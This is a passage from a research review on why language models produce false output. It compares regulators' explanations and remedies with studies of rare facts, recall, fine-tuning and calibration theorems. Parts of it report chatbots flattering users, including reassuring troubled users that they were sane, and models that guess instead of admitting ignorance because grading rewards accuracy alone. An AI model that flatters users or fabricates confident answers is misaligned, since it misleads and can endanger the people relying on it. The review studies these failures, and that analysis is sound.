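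NIST files several checks on data under risks other than false output. It puts a review of the data's accuracy and representativeness under bias and intellectual property, and a check on where training data came from under "Information Integrity". This is consistent with its explanation that false output comes from the model's design, because cleaning the data would not remove such a problem. Testing does not remove it either, but an organisation can use it to measure how often false output occurs, which is useful to a buyer who cannot retrain the model.

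NIST's explanation is incomplete because its section on the causes of confabulation does not discuss abstention. The two OpenAI models compared on SimpleQA both predict tokens, but the one that abstained more often gave far fewer wrong answers. A reader could wrongly conclude from the phrase "natural result" that a given design produces a fixed amount of false output.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a remedy based only on data quality. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires the same systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan.

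Article 10 makes good sense for programs that classify. Training a cancer detector without images of healthy tissue, an example from Google Cloud, would be a clear failure to use representative data. But neither article explains why language models produce false output, and a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because it answers questions. Article 10's drafters were mostly dealing with other problems, such as discrimination, so it would be unfair to call the article a misdiagnosis of hallucination.

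China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to public chatbots. Article 7 requires providers to take effective steps to improve the quality of their training data, including its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Article 4 requires effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. The measures do not explain how better training data leads to more accurate output. A provider that relied on Article 7 alone could reduce the falsehoods its model repeats from training data without doing much about those it makes up. Article 4 is more flexible, because a provider could meet it with better data, retrieval or a model that abstains more often.

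### American rules on admitting uncertainty

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

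This requirement suits hallucination, but the order does not base it on any explanation of hallucination. It blames inaccuracy on ideology, in particular "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it says developers build into their models. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in images. The order attributes this to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Even if that is right about the images, it does not explain why ChatGPT made up an airline case.

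Its wording also leaves a gap. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty applies where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which concerns the state of the evidence, not what the model has learned. Reliable information about Kalai's birthday exists, but DeepSeek-V3 had not learned it. Read literally, the clause would cover a disputed date in ancient history but not a settled fact that the model never learned. The general duty to be truthful would still cover the false birthday, and an agency could reasonably read the clause more broadly. But most fabrications come from gaps in what a model has learned, and a rule aimed at them would have to mention those gaps.

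Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires new contracts for language models to include terms on both principles. Agencies must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad output. They should treat the relevant terms as conditions of payment, so they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation.

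The more relevant questions are optional. An agency that decides it needs more information may ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that would affect "the factuality and grounding" of the output. It may also ask for the standing instructions that tell the model how to respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and for scores on tests of honesty or accuracy that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. The answers would give the agency some evidence of whether the developer had trained the model to guess. Vought does not say what a good answer would be, and his memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

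The requirement can change when a department writes it into a contract. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to the department's contracting officers, includes the duty to acknowledge uncertainty in its list of definitions. The attached contract clause instead defines truth-seeking as an orientation towards "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". The contractor must promise that it used reasonable processes to achieve this, including "curated data sources", appropriate benchmarks and safeguards against "hallucinated or fabricated content".

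The executive order had specified how a model should behave when the evidence is uncertain, but the clause mostly specifies how the contractor should prepare and describe the model, and the first item on its list is a data-quality remedy. The change may be accidental. The clause does keep some of the order's idea, since the contractor must document the subjects on which the system is less reliable and must not configure it to obscure the limits of its reliability. A system that confidently invents citations arguably breaks the second of these rules.

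The Department of Energy also tells its officers to set minimum thresholds for accuracy. This could favour the wrong product if accuracy means only the share of correct answers. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A threshold of 23% would admit o4-mini and exclude gpt-5-thinking-mini. An officer could avoid this by also setting a maximum for wrong answers.

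### The attorneys general and human ratings

American attorneys general have made the clearest accusation against post-training. In December 2025, a group of them wrote to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the signatories, who include officials from US territories and the District of Columbia.

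The letter defines a delusional output broadly, as anything "either false or likely to mislead the user", as well as output in which a chatbot poses as human. *Varghese* would qualify, but the letter instead describes deaths, hospital admissions and conversations with children. It quotes chatbots assuring troubled users that they were sane or that the chatbot was real.

The attorneys general blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that uses human ratings. If people prefer answers that agree with them to answers that correct them, the model will tend to agree. The attorneys general write that the method is "known to encourage model outputs that match user beliefs over truthful, objective outputs", and cite a research paper on sycophancy. They add that the problem can get worse when developers give too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks,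 citing OpenAI's account of its own mistake.

The letter's explanation is more specific than the EDPB taskforce's "current training approach" and fits the incidents the letter describes, but it covers only part of what the letter calls delusional. Someone who asks for a stranger's birthday hasn't stated a belief for the model to agree with, so a preference for agreement can't explain why the model gives a date. Legal research is an intermediate case. Schwartz made clear which holdings he wanted, and Fisher observed that models often misstate real cases in favour of the person asking. Training on ratings might contribute to that pattern, although neither the letter nor Fisher's opinion tests this.

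The letter makes 16 demands, and the companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. The first addresses the stated cause by requiring training for everyone who supplies the ratings. That is practical for paid raters but hardly for the millions of users who click thumbs up or thumbs down. Another would separate safety decisions from the pursuit of revenue, which might reduce the temptation to train for approval. Most of the others would make sense whatever the cause, including safety tests before release, permanent on-screen warnings, independent audits and product recalls. The Attorneys General also want companies to report publicly on their datasets and on any changes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluation after a bad output. None of the demands would require companies to give ratings less influence or to reward a model for answering "I don't know".

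### Causes and measures compared

The table lists the regulators and lawmakers by date. "None" means that the text sets a requirement without explaining why models produce false output.

| Body | Date | Stated cause | Requested measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, interim measures | August 2023 | None | Better training data; more accurate and reliable output |
| ICO, consultation | April 2024 | Probabilistic models; inaccurate training data can contribute | Curated data, clear limits on use, confidence scores |
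| EDPB taskforce | May 2024 | Probabilistic system and "current training approach" | Warnings to users, which do not by themselves satisfy the accuracy principle |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | 2024 | None | For high-risk systems, good data and a declared level of accuracy |
| Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information | July 2024 | Output newly generated from probabilities | Correction or erasure of false output, not of the model |
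| NIST | July 2024 | Design of the models, which predict likely text | Mostly testing, monitoring and checking of citations |
| ICO, response | December 2024 | Inaccurate data adds to errors but is not the only cause | Developers to know and disclose how accurate their data is |
| US executive order | July 2025 | Ideology built into models | Truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty |
| Attorneys General | December 2025 | Training on human ratings, mainly for sycophancy | Training for raters, tests, warnings, audits, recalls |
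| Vought | December 2025 | None beyond the order's | Contract terms; optional questions about training and honesty tests |
| Department of Energy | May 2026 | None | Curated data, benchmarks, safeguards, documented limits |

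## What missing, false and biased training data explain

Institutions that blame the data usually use a short phrase, such as Fisher's "insufficient training data" or the "incomplete, biased, or otherwise flawed training data" of *Malone-Bey*. These phrases conflate four claims. The training text may lack a fact or mention it too rarely, it may state something false, it may give a slanted picture of its subject, or it may be out of date. Each claim predicts a different kind of error. In principle, an experimenter can apply the removal test to each claim by changing the training text.

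### Facts that rarely appear

The evidence is best for missing and rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in models' training text that were relevant to a given question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They compared these counts with the accuracy of several models whose training text was public. The largest, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

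Questions about rare facts might be harder in themselves, so Kandpal and colleagues checked this in two ways. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas the models did worst on them. The researchers also trained a model, then retrained it from scratch after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents and was poor both times on questions with few. This comes close to testing the effect of removal alone, but the deletion took out about 30% of the training text. The document counts were also rough, since only about 60% of the 300 documents checked contained relevant information.

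BLOOM is now an old model, but later work has found the same relationship. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on about 97 million educational web pages that anyone can search. They searched those pages for the answers to two standard sets of questions, and used another model to check that matching pages answered the question. Of the questions whose answers they found, a mid-sized nanochat model got 19.6% right in one set and 11.4% in the other, compared with 0.8% and 1.5% of the questions whose answers they didn't find. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 pages as when it appeared in five or fewer.

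A small model almost never knows a fact that its training text lacks, but the same model also failed on at least four-fifths of the questions whose answers were in the text. *LMEnt* (2025), which followed a model through pretraining, likewise concludes that frequent facts are easier to recall but that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets. A question's wording also affects recall. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose with both the frequency of the person or thing a question referred to and the frequency of the particular name it used.

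### American case law

The most relevant study for courts is *Large Legal Fictions*, by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024). They drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the federal courts and asked four models up to 14 kinds of question about them, from whether a case exists to what it held. On the questions with checkable answers, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. These rates are for 2023 models, and Lou and Shin (2026) write in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that models have since improved "by leaps and bounds".

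The pattern of errors is more useful than the error rates. The models did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on appeals court cases and worst on cases from the district courts, where most federal cases begin. Among Supreme Court cases, errors dropped steeply for roughly the most prominent tenth, judged by how other cases cite them. A data gap would produce this pattern, since people write far more about famous decisions than obscure ones.

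However, Dahl and colleagues did not count training documents, so prominence is only a proxy for frequency. Some of the difference between courts also comes from the questions. One task gave the model a case's name and citation and asked which court had decided it. A citation to the U.S. Reports identifies the court, because that series contains only Supreme Court decisions, and the models made almost no errors on these cases. They were wrong more than 80% of the time on district court decisions, where the citation left 94 possible courts. Prominence also does not always help. Among the federal appeal courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

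Studies from other countries found similar patterns but don't establish the cause. *Place Matters* (2025) reports an error rate of 56% for Australian family law, which is mostly federal, and 68% for crime and traffic matters, which are mostly state law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models hallucinated 66.9% of the precedents they mentioned but only 14.8% of the statutes. Statutes presumably appear in far more documents than any single precedent, but statutes and precedents also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

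Newer models do not always hallucinate fewer citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

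A shortage of data is a poor explanation for that rise, because OpenAI is unlikely to have trained GPT-5.1 on less case law than its predecessors. The obscurity of the cases does not explain it well either. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, while the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases, yet one of them had the lowest hallucination rate.

### Facts a model has stored but does not recall

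In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models get facts wrong because they never learned them, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked questions without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, they might ask a model where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

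GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% when they answered immediately and 11–12% when they reasoned first. Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It could immediately recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited.

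The gap between storage and recall is partly due to how the two were defined. A model passed the storage test if it usually succeeded at either of two tasks, but passed the recall test only if it usually answered all four questions correctly. Calderon and colleagues also acknowledge that Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent. A model is much less likely to have stored the holding of an obscure district court case.

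*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a different method. The researchers gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer and had them complete it. In English, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers of two or more tokens, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The right token can help a model guess the answer as well as recall it, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. But the models also solved most of these questions without the token when they reasoned before answering.

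"Insufficient training data" is the wrong explanation for errors of this kind if it means that the fact was missing from the data. It may still be right in a weaker sense, because facts that appear often are easier to recall as well as more likely to be stored. A developer might therefore reduce these errors by adding text, but could also do so without new text by having the model reason before answering.

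### False statements in the training text

Researchers can test the effect of false text directly by adding known falsehoods to the training data and seeing whether the model repeats them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, did something close to this during fine-tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from sample answers. They invented place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and trained a model to assign each one to a real country. The model learned all of these false facts, even when there were a million.

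This supports the claim that models reproduce false statements they have learned. Pretraining is less clear-cut, because the web often contains true statements that contradict a false one. Alansari and Luqman list such conflicts among the causes of factual contradictions.

An invented court case is usually a different kind of error because, as with *Varghese*, there is no document that the model could have copied. Liu and colleagues describe a litigant without a lawyer who cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case. In another filing, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision called *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York. The name was plausible, but no law report pairs it with that number. Legal databases do not cover the whole web, so one such citation could have come from a stray source,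 but that is not a believable explanation for thousands of them.

Repeating a question is another way to check whether a model learned a particular falsehood from its training data, since it should then tend to give the same false answer again. When Dahl and colleagues asked models twice for the central holding of the same case, the answers contradicted each other at least 63% of the time. A single mistaken document would not produce two incompatible holdings. The cases were real, but the same reasoning applies to an invented case that changes from one attempt to the next.

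The exception, which may be becoming more common, is a fake case that a model learned from its training data. Judges and journalists have printed the name *Varghese* many times since 2023, so a newer model could have learned it this way. Most of those pages call the case fake, but filings that cite invented cases without any correction also become public. If a model learned a fake case from such a filing, it would be correct to blame the data, although the false data would have come from a language model.

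### Slanted and outdated text

There is less evidence about biased training data. Dahl and colleagues asked models who wrote the majority opinion in Supreme Court cases and found that each model named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, a famous judge of the early 19th century, and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. Dahl and colleagues suggest that the models learned these preferences from their training text, but they did not count how often each justice appears in it.

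Llama 2 and PaLM 2 favoured different names, which is a reason to doubt that a slant in their training text explains the preference. Kandpal and colleagues found that five public collections of training text were very similar in which trivia questions they covered heavily and which lightly. If the legal text behind the two models was equally similar, a slant in it would not explain why one preferred Story and the other McLean. A slant also affects only which name a model gives when it does not know the answer, and does not explain why it gives a name at all.

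Outdated training text should make models ignorant of recent decisions and reliant on law that has since changed. Some evidence supports the first effect. Dahl and colleagues found the most errors on the newest and oldest Supreme Court cases, and the fewest on those decided between 1953 and 1969. Few people had written about the newest cases when developers collected the training text. The oldest had been available for up to two centuries, so the scarcity of text about them explains those errors better than the age of the training text does.

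Another of their tests shows that the age of the training text may matter little. They asked models what year a Supreme Court case was overruled, using only cases that never had been. A model trained on outdated text should make the opposite mistake and treat overruled cases as good law. Across this task and a similar one about nonexistent dissents, three of the models accepted the false premise in 52% to 99% of their answers. Llama 2 accepted it in only 2%, but often because it denied that a real case or judge existed. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, still describe failures on time-dependent knowledge as poorly characterised.

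### When correct data makes a model worse

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that teaching a model new facts can make it hallucinate more, even though this is the obvious remedy if it hallucinates because it lacks facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had been pretrained but not post-trained. They tested what it already knew by asking it each question many times with different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of question-and-answer pairs, with different shares of unknown facts. They took all the answers from Wikidata, a public database, and treated them as correct.

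The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to how many unknown facts it learned. In the most extreme comparison, the model was tested on facts it had known reliably before fine-tuning. It answered 55.8% correctly after long training on unknown facts alone, and 98.4% after equally long training on well-known facts. Gekhman and colleagues avoided most of the drop in accuracy by stopping the training early or removing the unknown facts.

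One popular theory was that such training, by making a model state facts it does not know, teaches it to state things without any basis. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the effect in newer models, with a loss of about 15 percentage points, and used their invented places to test the theory. Training on a million invented places with realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million with random codes for names reduced it by no more than 4. If the theory explained most of the loss, both sets should have done similar harm. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently disturbs what the model has stored about similar names, such as Milan. Case names, which reuse the same surnames and companies, might suffer the same interference, but neither team tested them.

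Kaplan and colleagues also cut the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for drifting away from its earlier outputs, and it still learned nearly all the new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that mixing in a few known facts late in training also helps. These results are a reason to fine-tune carefully, but they do not show that adding facts during pretraining does harm. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their factual knowledge during pretraining.

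### Not knowing and answering anyway

The claim about missing and rare facts has the strongest support of the four, because deleting documents from a model's training data made it worse at answering questions about the facts in them. In the newest models, though, failure to recall learned facts may cause more of the errors on well-documented subjects than missing facts do. False text explains repeated myths and some false accusations, but hardly any invented cases. Slanted text may influence which wrong answer a model gives, but the evidence is only correlational. Outdated text explains why models don't know about recent decisions and probably why they sometimes rely on overruled law, but it can't explain invented cases.

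A data gap explains why the model does not know the answer, but all four leave open why it answers anyway. A lawyer who has never heard of a case can say so. Dahl and colleagues report that the models they tested rarely declined to answer and were more confident than their accuracy justified.

One result in the same study shows that a model can give fewer false answers about a group of cases without knowing more about them. With a few worked examples to follow, GPT-4 gave a false citation for 69% of Supreme Court cases but only 27% of district court cases. It almost certainly did not know the district court cases better, since the other three models got at least 94% of those citations wrong. Dahl and colleagues count an abstention as a non-hallucination, so GPT-4 most likely abstained more often on the more obscure district court cases.

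A model may also answer when it lacks a fact that training could not have supplied. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which users' requests left out information that the task required. The models filled in an assumed value without saying so 41.1% of the time. No training text could have contained what a particular user left out, but the models could have asked for it.

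## Why a model trained on error-free text still makes things up

Models answer questions whose answers they have not learned partly because of pretraining itself. Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that this cause would remain even if every sentence in the training text were true. One of their examples is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can use word probabilities to make a good suggestion, such as "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to write such posts from scratch will write mostly false ones, because very few of the plausible combinations of person, food, place and day ever happened.

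The mathematics in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts and abstention, which Kalai and Vempala left out. The paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, revises the September 2025 preprint. It also argues that accuracy-only grading makes hallucination persist after pretraining, but its theorems about pretraining do not depend on that argument.

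### Sorting statements and writing them

The proof compares writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of sorting, or deciding whether a given statement is true. Someone who can't tell which of 365 dates is a stranger's birthday can't reliably write down the right one either. Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into an inequality by using the language model itself as the sorter.

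They start with a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error. Half of the sorting test consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in real text, and the other half consists of errors chosen evenly at random. The sorter accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Otherwise it rejects the statement. Any language model can serve as a sorter in this way, because every language model assigns a probability to each statement. Theorem 1 of the *Nature* paper then states:

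err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a statement it writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the sorting test that the sorter gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of errors. Falsehoods usually far outnumber truths, so |V|/|E| is small.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

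The proof treats the sorter's two kinds of mistake separately. If the sorter accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The sorting test presents the same error with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the model writes it at least twice as often as the test presents it.

If the sorter rejects valid statements, the argument relies on calibration. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up 30% of real text. A calibrated model also puts 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Nearly all of that 30% falls on errors, because there are at most |V| valid statements below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The same rejections lower the sorter's accuracy by only 15 percentage points, because valid statements make up half of the test. This is why the inequality has a factor of 2.

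Anything that makes true statements hard to tell from false ones therefore also makes a calibrated model write false ones. There may be no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, or the model may be too simple to capture a pattern that does exist. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If "she" and "he" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much correct text it was trained on.

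The theorem applies whether or not a language model writes one word at a time, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for successive words. Kalai and colleagues remark in the preprint that people also produce one word at a time. The English guidance for judges is slightly off when it explains errors by the "most likely combination of words", because the errors come from fitting a model to the overall distribution of text. A model that composed whole paragraphs at once would make them too.

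### One unknown birthday

As an example of the inequality, suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and, for now, that real text always answers a question about a birthday with a date. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 possible statements, of which 1 is valid and 364 are errors. Nothing in the training text favors any date for this person, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. If it writes a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, or about 99.73% of the time.

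The sorter's threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is slightly lower, the sorter rejects all 365 dates. It is right about every error and wrong about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The sorter accepts nothing, so δ compares zero with zero and is 0. The theorem gives

err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 1 − 1/364,

which is also about 99.73%. The lower bound and the true error rate differ by less than one part in 100,000.

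The model in this example makes up a date because it has no information about the real one and imitates text that gives dates, even though the text it learned from contains no errors and nobody has rewarded it for guessing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that removing errors from the training text and adding examples of "I don't know" would not prevent most hallucinations. Suppose a model has not learned to answer a certain kind of question, and one in ten answers to such questions in the text is "I don't know". A calibrated model will then abstain one time in ten and guess the other nine. The abstentions in the text reflect what its writers did not know, which has little to do with what the model has failed to learn.

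### Facts that appear once

To predict a hallucination rate, we need to know how often a model will face a question like this. Nobody can directly count the birthdays missing from a training text, so Kalai and Vempala estimate them from the facts that appear in it exactly once, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those birthdays appear only once. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 do not include that person's birthday. A new mention from outside the text is much like the removed one, so about 20% of new mentions should concern a birthday that the text lacks. If every birthday in a text appears many times, the text probably covers most of the birthdays that people write about.

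The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear once, divided by the number of training examples. If a text mentions Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice, and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, although half of the four people are singletons. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

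where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Their example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The 20% is an approximation for very large training sets. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives about 19%. With a million it gives just under 8%, and with 10,000 it gives a negative number, which is uninformative. The result also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the text answers them. Users who mostly asked about obscure people would get more false dates.

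A model's errors can fall on facts that never appeared in its training text, rather than on those that appeared once. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that recalls every answer in its training text, even those that appeared once, and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher bound from the same assumptions. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that real models also forget facts they encountered once, which adds errors that the theorem does not count.

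The supplement's key step is to treat the missing birthdays as if they were chosen at random after training, which is possible because the training text carries no information about them. Whatever the sorter has already decided about each date, it will then be wrong half the time on average. A better training method cannot improve on this, because the text contains nothing about those birthdays to learn.

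### What the proofs assume

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, which strengthens their conclusion, because a model that also learns falsehoods should do worse. They also assume that each fact can be written in only one way, and they expect more hallucinations when it can be written in several.

Calibration matters more. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually followed. If a model gave the statements above its threshold too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty. The quantity δ measures how much the penalty could fall per unit of scaling, so it should be close to zero once training has settled. This is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gave every statement the same probability would satisfy it without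 having learned anything. In OpenAI's tests with multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training, but such questions are only an approximate check on a theory about free-form writing.

The singleton result also applies only to facts with no pattern behind them. Kalai and Vempala contrast these with systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from a rule without having seen that pair. Legal facts include both kinds. A docket number is about as arbitrary as a birthday, but a lawyer could often guess a court's decision from the facts of the dispute, and a model might too. The theorem should therefore apply better to citations than to holdings.

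### Invented cases and the singleton result

Kalai and Vempala give a reason to doubt that ChatGPT invented *Varghese* because many court cases appear only once in its training text. They mention the fine in Castel's case in their introduction, but they argue that references to publications do not fit the singleton result well. People publish work to draw attention to it, so an article's title usually appears many times, for example on its author's website, in a list of publications and in other articles. The singleton rate should therefore be low, and inventing references should not be statistically necessary. Kalai and colleagues repeat the point in *Nature* and suggest that poor models may be the cause instead, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

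Court decisions probably vary more than publications, and a routine district court order may appear only once or twice. The errors that Dahl and colleagues found in district court citations are consistent with a high singleton rate for such cases, but neither paper estimates the rate for case law.

A different part of the theory fits *Varghese* better. Kalai and Vempala note that a prompt may have no true completion, such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". A calibrated model will probably continue with names, because writers who begin a sentence like that rarely stop to admit that they don't know them. Schwartz's request for more cases had the same effect if no real case supported his argument, because legal writing that announces a supporting authority nearly always goes on to cite one. This agrees with the observation in *In re Richburg* that hallucinations are more likely when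 few or no authorities satisfy the request.

### How a model can escape the bound

The result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to pretrained models that stay calibrated to their text. The title is easy to misread, and Kalai and Vempala warn that the result does not make hallucination inevitable. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues describes a program that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and prints "I don't know" for everything else.

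The formula accounts for such programs through δ. Suppose the answer to the birthday question in real text is always a date, and a program always answers "I don't know". The program gives all its probability to a response that never appears in the real text, so δ is 1 and the lower bound on its errors falls below zero.

A high δ doesn't guarantee truthfulness, though. A program that always gave 3 July as the birthday of someone born in autumn would have a δ of 1 and would always be wrong. Post-training has to move a model away from its training text and towards abstaining when it lacks the answer. A model that abstains in these cases is miscalibrated only in the sense that it no longer imitates the text, and it can still report its confidence accurately.

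More data can lower the bound too. If later text repeats the birthdays that used to appear once, the singleton rate falls and the model has fewer to guess. But larger collections also add new people and events. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a roughly constant share of items appears once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton. Duplicating the whole text would reduce the singleton rate to zero without adding any information, but the estimate would no longer be valid because it requires independent examples.

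Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. They show that, under Kalai and Vempala's original assumptions, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone will not change that, and the model can avoid hallucinating only by repeating its training text. This result relies on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so reasoning cannot help. It also comes from the version of the theory without prompts, and it does not rule out a model that answers what it has learned and otherwise abstains.

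### Experiments with rare facts

The most direct test is in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). ("Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's word for a singleton.) Miao and Kearns took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on sets of 10,000 examples and varied how often the facts were repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

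The slope is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton rate. But it means the singleton rate alone is a poor predictor of how often a particular model will hallucinate. Miao and Kearns report that the exact relationship varied so much between models and data sets that they preferred to study its direction instead.

They also fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower rates again meant fewer hallucinations. They then deliberately miscalibrated one model by repeating 5% of its examples ten times near the end of training, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, while an untreated model's accuracy kept improving slowly. In the GPT-2 models, the same kind of repetition reduced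 hallucination by 8–10% when it came at the start of training but increased it when it came at the end.

These results support the theory's account of the cause, since hallucination changed when Miao and Kearns changed how often facts appeared. However, the models are tiny by current standards, and fine-tuning on biographies differs from pretraining on the web. The test is also less independent than it looks. The journal lists the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI; and S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

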